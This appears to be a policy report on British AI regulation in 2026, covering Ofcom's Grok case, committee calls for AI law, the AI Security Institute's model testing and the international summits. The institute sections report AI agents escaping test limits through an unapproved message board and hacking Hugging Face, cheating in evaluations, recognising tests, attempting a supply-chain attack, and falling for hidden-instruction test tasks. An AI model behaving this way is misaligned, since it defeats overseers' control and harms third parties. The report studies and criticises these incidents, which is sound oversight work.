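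The investigation is based on a binding law, the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The Act lets Ofcom fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* covers suspected intimate image abuse, child sexual abuse material and pornography that children could see. Breeze told the human rights committee that Ofcom was also examining whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy.

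X changed its product within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any finding against it. Authorities abroad were also acting, so Ofcom was not the only cause, but the threat of a large fine probably helped. The five AI principles carry no such threat. The Online Safety Act did not prevent the harm, however. In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, its reply to a 7 January request for information, Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or its sister company xAI over AI-generated intimate images.

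The case also exposed a gap in the Act, which covers three kinds of service: those where users share content with one another, search engines, and providers of pornography. Grok's images appeared on X, which is covered as a social network. A chatbot may not be covered if people use it alone and it does not search the live web. Ofcom (2026) noted this limit in its 3 February update on the investigation. Parliament passed the Act almost a year after ChatGPT launched, but the Act's categories reflect older kinds of online service.

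Ministers responded by seeking powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring more chatbots within the Online Safety Act. Narayan said that developers would face separate criminal liability over models able to create child sexual abuse material. Ministers also planned to ban "nudification" tools, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked. Burton pointed out in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that it was unclear whether the ban would cover a system like Grok, which has many other uses.

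Narayan believes AI regulation should work this way, with the government identifying a particular harm and closing the gap that allowed it. The method suits harms that are easy to see. Sexualised pictures of real people caused an immediate outcry, whereas a benefits claimant or job applicant may never learn that software made a mistake.

### Two committees ask for new law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with less visible harms of that kind. Its report of 14 September 2026 called the law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. It found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but that no single body coordinated their work, so people could suffer harm and have no redress.

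The committee asked for an AI bill and a new independent regulator. The bill, as described in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), would sort AI systems by risk and impose more demanding duties on the riskier ones. Using AI to plan a party would carry few obligations, but a system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Each company in the supply chain would have to check for such risks in proportion to its role. In the earlier example of recruitment software, the vendor and perhaps the model developer would have duties as well as the supermarket.

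The committee proposed banning some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It went much further than most proposals by also seeking to ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, for instance because they could escape human control. The details of the bans would follow a public consultation.

Much of this resembles the EU's AI Act, which the committee called a possible "point of departure". But in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. The committee would keep one feature of the British tradition, with Parliament putting broad principles in the statute and leaving the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to change.

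A second committee focused on the developers of frontier models. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's software agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah described the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, and asked whether companies had to report such events and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

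On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British framework and argued that voluntary cooperation could not fill them (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee had opened its inquiry five weeks earlier with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

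The most basic gap is access to models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no legal right to see one before release. A second gap is the lack of any official definition of acceptable risk. If the institute found that a model gave a novice useful help with a cyberattack, somebody would have to decide whether the help was serious enough to justify delaying the model, and Parliament has set no threshold for that decision. The government also lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment, which it would need to enforce a threshold. A developer that disagrees with the institute's assessment can currently release the model anyway.

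These three gaps depend on one another. A right to inspect models would produce better information but would not stop a dangerous release. A power to block releases would be hard to use fairly without reliable tests and a published standard.

The committee also found insufficient controls on how developers train models and use them internally before release, and no compulsory reporting of incidents. The Hugging Face incident falls under both gaps. Rules that apply only when a product reaches customers would not have covered the OpenAI agents, because the agents caused the damage during a test.

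Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall those copies the way it could withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers. The committee therefore wanted stronger safeguards before developers release such models. It acknowledged that Britain can do only so much, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

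The remaining gaps concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee did not think any one law could deal with all ten. It proposed combining targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

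Both committees wanted Parliament to bind developers, but their priorities differed. The human rights committee's bill would help most with ordinary systems that make decisions about people, including many built on modest models. A law designed around the first few gaps the business committee identified might not cover those systems. The government's own plans for a bill were always narrow. In October 2025, a witness told the human rights inquiry that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

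### The case for keeping the existing regulators

Both reports leave a need for regulators who know their own fields. Asked about a single regulator, Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson thought the government should first fund existing regulators properly and help them work together. A new body would need many of the specialists those regulators are already trying to hire.

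In 2024 the House of Commons science committee also endorsed the sectoral approach, WiredGov reported, but it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Narayan defended the approach in February 2026 by arguing that AI is more like the internet or statistics than a medicine. On this view AI has too many uses for one approval system, and existing laws on discrimination or privacy apply whatever method a company uses. The comparison works well for a bank's fraud detector but is less convincing for a frontier model whose developer cannot fully predict its behaviour. Narayan partly conceded this by stressing the institute's tests before release.

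Existing regulators can also act faster. Ofcom opened its Grok investigation within a week of contacting X, using a statute it already enforced. The promised AI bill has still not reached Parliament, and even after a bill passes, a new regulator needs time to hire staff and write its codes.

The Online Safety Act supports another argument, that AI laws become outdated. Parliament listed the services it wanted to cover, and a new kind of product soon fell outside the list. A detailed AI act could have the same problem. Data protection law has lasted better because it binds companies to general principles that are not tied to a particular technology. Malcolm told the human rights committee that those principles had held up over time, but admitted that some are hard to apply to AI. For example, people have a right to get their data deleted, but a developer may be unable to remove one person's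 data from a trained model.

The risk that rules will become outdated is therefore a better argument against detailed rules than against binding ones. If existing regulators could enforce the five principles and update the details in codes, Britain would keep most of the benefits that the model's defenders claim for it, although frontier developers would still need separate treatment.

The cost of the present arrangement is harder to judge, because nobody has published a convincing comparison of its savings and its costs. It saves the government the expense of a new regulator and spares small firms new duties. But someone has to pay when harm goes undetected, and firms told the Treasury Committee that uncertainty was holding them back.

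### The Burnham government's position

Andy Burnham's government has not committed to an approach since taking office in July 2026. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. Two weeks later Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

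The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but came on 20 November, after campaigners had complained to Burnham about the missed deadline in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The reply stresses the role of existing regulators, which amounts to a defence of the 2023 design, and Business Quarter reported no commitment in it to the committee's bill or its single regulator. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply to the business committee is not due until January 2027.

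Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a partial answer before then, when Byrne questioned him at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November. Byrne published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham set out four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends. Byrne welcomed them as close to the committee's own. The second and third correspond to gaps identified in its report, but companies remain free to refuse because these are only principles.

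Burnham wants an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact, before any domestic bill, and the government hopes to secure it at a G20 summit in November 2027. A practical reason for this order is that most frontier developers are based abroad and would find one shared set of requirements easier to follow than a separate British one. Burnham also said that people in the leading AI companies had told the government that intervention was needed.

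The plan's weakness is that it makes British law wait for governments with very different views. Many of the two committees' proposals need no foreign agreement, such as a duty to report incidents in Britain or better redress for people whom software treats unfairly. The government had also been slow to join at least one international effort. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that, as of late September, Britain had not signed a declaration led by Finland calling for AI to remain under human control.

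Burnham accepted that governments might have to begin introducing safeguards before the summit because the technology is moving so quickly. If ministers wait until the summit, more than three years will have passed since they first promised Parliament a law.

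## The AI Security Institute and the institutes modelled on it

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside DSIT, provides most of the British government's first-hand knowledge of frontier models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of a Downing Street meeting earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could not develop effective AI regulation until they understood the technology better.

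The institute is well funded by the standards of British regulation, with a budget almost four times that of the EHRC. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page, and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025.

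### From access to findings

Testing a model before release starts with an agreement. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government that includes a commitment to work with the institute. These memoranda record what the two sides intend to do, and a court would not normally enforce them. Google DeepMind has a research partnership that also covers shared data and joint publications.

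The developer then lets the institute's researchers use a version of the model before the public can. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

The researchers measure dangerous capabilities, or what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. The quickest method is to ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. But a model that can answer questions about hacking may be unable to carry out an attack, so the institute also builds simulated computer networks and has AI agents try to break into them over many steps. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*.

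AI models have improved quickly on these measures. In 2023 the best models could manage cyber security tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025 models had begun to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40% in about the same period. Newer models have exceeded the trend in the institute's cyber tests.

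Researchers also test the model's safeguards. A developer may train its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon and add filters to catch what this training misses. The researchers look for "jailbreaks", or ways around these defences. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, they found dozens of weaknesses in 2025, including new "universal" jailbreaks that work on many requests.

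The institute passes its findings to ministers and officials, and to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before launch. It also runs exercises with national security bodies to prepare them for new capabilities. The institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared results mainly with government and the companies. It now publishes more evaluations of named models, some of them unflattering. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

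All these results depend on how the researchers run the test. The institute has found that agents score higher when they can use more computing power, so a test with a low computing limit can make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 one agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

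Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 the institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on). The institute has since made its test environment more secure and says more work remains.

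### What the institute cannot do

The institute has no legal power to see an unreleased model or delay its launch, as the Commons business committee complained. It also cannot require a company to fix a weakness. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper that assesses several systems of AI governance, companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time, and nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when one refuses access before release.

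The institute does not need permission to test a model that is already public. In July 2026, for instance, it and its American counterpart published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The institute depends on developers most before a model is released, when a finding could still prevent harm.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a coming AI bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. That bill has not appeared, and the institute is still part of DSIT, the department responsible for promoting the AI industry.

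### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said the institute's work would not change. But Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that it would no longer focus on bias or free speech.

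Critics also saw a change of loyalties. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) pointed to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned that security flaws in frontier models make them dangerous in military use. A body that helps the armed forces use these models may find it harder to advise against their use.

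The new name has changed the institute's research less than either side implied. Since February 2025, the institute has studied whether chatbots mislead voters, whether models identify themselves as AI when asked, and how well they persuade people, the last in an experiment with more than 76,000 participants. But its blog posts up to October 2026 include no study of discrimination in hiring or welfare benefits, the kinds of harm that most concerned the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

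### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's influence depends on whether ministers listen to it, as the prime minister did in November 2026. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which the institute also published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee.

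The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They could not say how far this would go, or whether AI systems might one day design better successors without people, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Byrne reproduced, they said they believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

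The warning is credible because the institute has worked inside the companies' testing process for three years. It is still a prediction, and the directors acknowledged their uncertainty. Burnham responded by offering the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries, but he did not give it any new powers. The Prime Minister's Office also announced that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

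### Institutes in other countries

Other governments set up similar bodies within months, and the table compares them. Most of the size figures date from an institute's launch, so they only roughly indicate its current size.

| Institute | Founded | Host | Size | Main tasks | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | DSIT | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | Testing frontier models; research on safeguards and control | None |
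| United States: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; renamed June 2025 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10m from Congress for 2024 | Testing for national security risks; measurement standards | None; voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Over 125 staff | Supervising general-purpose models; coordinating the AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict sales and impose fines |
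| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | A few dozen staff in 2025 | Guides to evaluation; coordination between ministries | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50m for the centre from 2022 | Testing methods, including for Asian languages | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | C$50m over five years | Research, much of it through universities; testing | None |
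| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned | Evaluation and policy research | None; a ministry enforces the country's AI law |
| India: AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, in the IT ministry | A hub working through universities and other partners | Research and tools for Indian conditions | None |
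| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Overseen by the national security secretariat and the economy ministry | No separate organisation; pools four existing bodies | Evaluation and security research | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025; opened 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m at launch | Testing; advice to government and regulators | None |

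The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with enforcement powers, because the AI Act created duties for developers that a regulator had to enforce. The Office also tests models. Most of the other bodies are much smaller than the British institute. Canada's launch budget, for example, is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what Britain spends on its institute.

The American institute has also changed its purpose. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and put more emphasis on national security and competition with foreign AI. In a note on the institute's international work, NIST (2026) said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

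### Why governments could copy it quickly

A government can create an institute of this kind without legislation. A minister can set one up inside a department, as in Britain, or give the title to an existing organisation. Singapore chose a university research centre, and France asked four public bodies to work together. Araujo, Fort and Guest noted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that the Singaporean centre and the EU AI Office acted as safety institutes internationally, although neither used the name.

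Companies had little reason to object, because an institute without powers imposes no duties on them. It may even help them, since it finds flaws in their products at public expense and tells them in private.

Britain also made much of its testing software public. In 2024 it released Inspect, which runs model tests, for anyone to use and adapt, and in June 2026 it published parts of the engineering systems behind its evaluations. It signed partnerships with the United States, Canada and, in May 2026, Australia. Under the Australian agreement, the two institutes track how frontier models could help with cyber-attacks or defend against them, according to ADS Group's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). The shared software and partnerships are direct evidence of policy transfer. But the United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain, so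 it cannot simply have copied a British institute that had already succeeded.

Experienced staff and access to unreleased models are much harder for a new institute to obtain than evaluation software. The British institute hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and developers had a reason to cooperate with a government that had computing power and close ties to the United States. A new institute with 30 staff can download Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, in an afternoon, but having it does not oblige companies in California to provide access to their unreleased models.

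The accident during British testing is another reason for caution. If a well-funded institute can lose control of an agent, a smaller one that tries the same experiments soon after opening could do worse. Pritchett and colleagues' warning against giving a new body complex tasks too early applies here even in rich countries. Small institutes might do better to begin by testing local languages or products already in use. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's published advice on this, which is to identify first the decision a test will inform, and then use simple tests to see whether a more expensive one is worthwhile.

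### The international network and its test of AI agents

Ten governments and institutions formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and the UK's role as coordinator.

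The new name fits the network's work, which is mostly about how to measure AI. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), on automated tests of language models. It covers choosing a suitable test, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. It is meant for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

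The network has published three joint testing exercises, and the third, from July 2025, examined AI agents. Britain led a part on cyber security, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exercise worked.

In Singapore's part, researchers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some requests were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, while others were innocent but contained a trap. An agent might have to read a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or post a set of tweets, one of which revealed a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so no real money or data moved. People who knew each language marked every attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other AI models marked the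 same attempts.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation, pass rates in some categories had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and tasks, but think the drop may indicate that agents are harder to make safe.

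An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for one of these last two reasons, so the pass rate reflects incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. Each result also came from a single run. The organisers intended to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

The results for the AI judges are more useful for that purpose. One judge disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, when a user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as harmless. Some also passed agents that had begun a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question.

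Both automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated marking makes large tests affordable, so an institute working in Kiswahili would have to pay for more human checking than one working in English. An institute in Nairobi may therefore find a test published in London harder to adopt than the test's software.

Singapore and South Korea followed the exercise with a joint study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which examined how agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks when nobody is attacking them.

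Members had unequal roles in the three exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some tests of their own in the third exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own methods.

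Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so a lack of money alone does not explain this, and the records do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role. Kenya has an institute, a permanent team and a seat in the network, but there is no public evidence that it could repeat the test without help. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

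### Whether testers should have legal powers

British ministers have defended the institute's lack of powers by arguing that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave this answer in October 2025 when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding functions, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her colleague Feryal Clark had given much the same answer in July, as Parallel Parliament recorded. This approach works for a bank's lending software, but it leaves unclear who should act on a danger that the institute finds in a general-purpose model before anyone has used it.

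A better argument for separating testing from enforcement is that a company will probably be more open about an unfinished model's weaknesses with researchers who cannot fine it. The science is also unsettled, and if every result had legal consequences, testers might keep to methods they could defend in court and avoid experimental ones that are more likely to reveal a new danger. Beaumont says developers continue to cooperate because the institute's work is rigorous and reproducible.

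But researchers who rely on a company's goodwill for permission to continue their work have a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody censors them. The institute has published criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that it has not simply given in to this pressure, but outsiders cannot know what it leaves out. Companies may also influence what other evaluators publish. At the hearing on 30 November, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

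The institute's accountability to Parliament is also weak. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee complained that the institute had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting.

The argument about openness is a better reason to deny testers the power to fine companies than to let companies decide whether testing happens at all. Britain's air accident investigators, for example, can demand evidence from an airline but do not license or punish it. Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a similar right to see models and leave decisions about releases to a regulator or a minister. This would close the first of the gaps that the Commons business committee identified. Companies might volunteer less once the law set out what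 they had to provide, so the right would need to cover internal documents and safety tests as well as the model. The EU AI Office combines testing and enforcement, so it may eventually provide evidence on how enforcement affects openness, but its full powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026.

A legal right to test models would not make the tests reliable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. It concludes that compulsory testing is necessary but insufficient if a model can hide its capabilities. Any law would therefore have to let the institute delay its verdict or report that it could not reach one.

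New powers over frontier developers would also do little to help the rejected job applicant, because a test of the model underlying the vendor's software might find nothing wrong. The network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but the AI Security Institute acknowledged in February 2026 that the members have not settled how.

Sector regulators are better suited to that kind of testing, but they have had far less money for it. The £10 million that the government set aside in 2024 for AI skills across all regulators is less than a sixth of what the institute receives in a year.

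## The summits: from Bletchley Park to the proposed Manchester Compact

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute and a series of international AI summits in the same week of November 2023. The summits became its main diplomatic channel on AI, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls the country a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts. At the summits, British ministers mostly promoted the testing of frontier models, and the five principles for regulators hardly featured. Later hosts invited more countries and shifted the agenda to other topics.

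| Summit | Who attended | Text | Who signed | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, the EU, AI companies and researchers | Bletchley Declaration | All 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | An international scientific report; an understanding on government testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders online; ministers from a wider group in person | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither | Company safety commitments; the network of institutes |
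| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India. The US and UK refused | Investment pledges; a foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China and the UK | Voluntary schemes to widen access to AI |

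### Bletchley Park: a narrow agenda

Rishi Sunak held the first summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. The guests included Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. Some Conservatives objected to inviting China. Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

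The Bletchley Declaration warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. Its main concerns were cyber security and biotechnology. It created no duties and left each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. That suited the EU, which was then finishing the AI Act.

The declaration also recommended that governments consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. This wording draws directly on British policy, since "pro-innovation" had been in the title of the British white paper seven months earlier. The influence was slight, however, because a government could sign the declaration without adopting any part of the British model.

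On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the heads of the leading companies. They agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Nobody can enforce this agreement, but the British institute's access to unreleased models began with it.

The narrow agenda drew criticism in Britain before any foreign host changed it. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the TUC, complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wanted governments to discuss harms that were already happening, such as unfair dismissal by software.

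### A scientific report for governments

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the research on advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, and the British institute provides its secretariat. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full report, and a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies advised them.

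The report summarises evidence on what AI can do, what risks follow and how well safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations. People often compare it with the reports of the UN's climate panel, but governments approve that panel's main summaries line by line, whereas Bengio and the other writers have the final say over their report. They can therefore work faster and write more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike.

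The United States, home to most of the leading developers, declined to back the report's 2026 edition. The report has still continued through two changes of British prime minister and a large change in the summits' agenda. Countries that want very different rules can use the same review of the evidence, and small governments without their own testing institute probably benefit most.

### Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusion

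Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met online and called for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, so the title already included two aims besides safety. They also agreed to link their new institutes, which led to the international network.

Ministers from a wider group met in person the next day and agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model gives too much help to someone making a chemical weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

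The Paris text contained no such thresholds, and Britain still has no official definition of acceptable risk. Governments left the companies to set these limits themselves.

### What the companies promised, and what they did

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. It was unusual for American and Chinese developers to accept the same text.

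Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would test for those risks. For example, a company might decide that no model may give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. It would then test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, the company would add safeguards, such as filters on biological questions, and check that they worked.

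In the strongest commitment, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had stayed below them, and the commitments set no penalty for companies that break them.

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, or three-fifths of the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI issued only a draft in time for the Paris summit. It said it would publish a final version within three months but took about six.

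The frameworks were weaker than that count suggests. SaferAI, a French non-profit, marked the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. It calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already in its rivals' documents. The strictness of the criteria cannot explain why companies fell so far short of what competitors were already doing, though criteria from aviation or nuclear power may be too strict for a field whose tests are still unreliable.

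Companies and their critics also disagreed about what the promises meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments require openness about testing but set no deadline, so nobody could settle the argument.

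Competition has put the most pressure on the promise to hold back a dangerous model. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safeguards already in place. A company that stops alone loses business and may not make anyone safer if its rivals carry on. That is a good reason for a single rule that applies to all of them, which twenty separate promises cannot provide.

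The understanding on testing reached at Bletchley has also proved fragile. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give the British institute access to its latest model before release. The refusal probably did not breach the Seoul text, under which companies are asked to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". MPs responded by summoning Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to answer questions about compulsory testing.

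The commitments made it normal for frontier developers to have a safety framework, which gave legislators something definite to require. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish one, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to write one. Britain, which helped draft the commitments, has no equivalent law.

### Paris: investment and a British refusal

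France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit and hosted it with India. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Safety became one of several subjects, alongside jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest.

About 60 countries signed the final statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and sustainable. The United States refused to sign, and its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

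The British government also refused to sign, although it had founded the summit series. It said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This objection had some merit, because the text contained little on the severe risks that Britain had put at the centre of Bletchley. Vance's objection was nearly the opposite, but it led to the same refusal. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, describe Britain as following the United States and link the decision to the government's search for economic growth. Three days after the summit ended, Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name.

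Britain wanted to lead, so its refusal to sign the statement was awkward. China and India signed it, and Britain had no alternative text for other governments to support.

### New Delhi: access to AI

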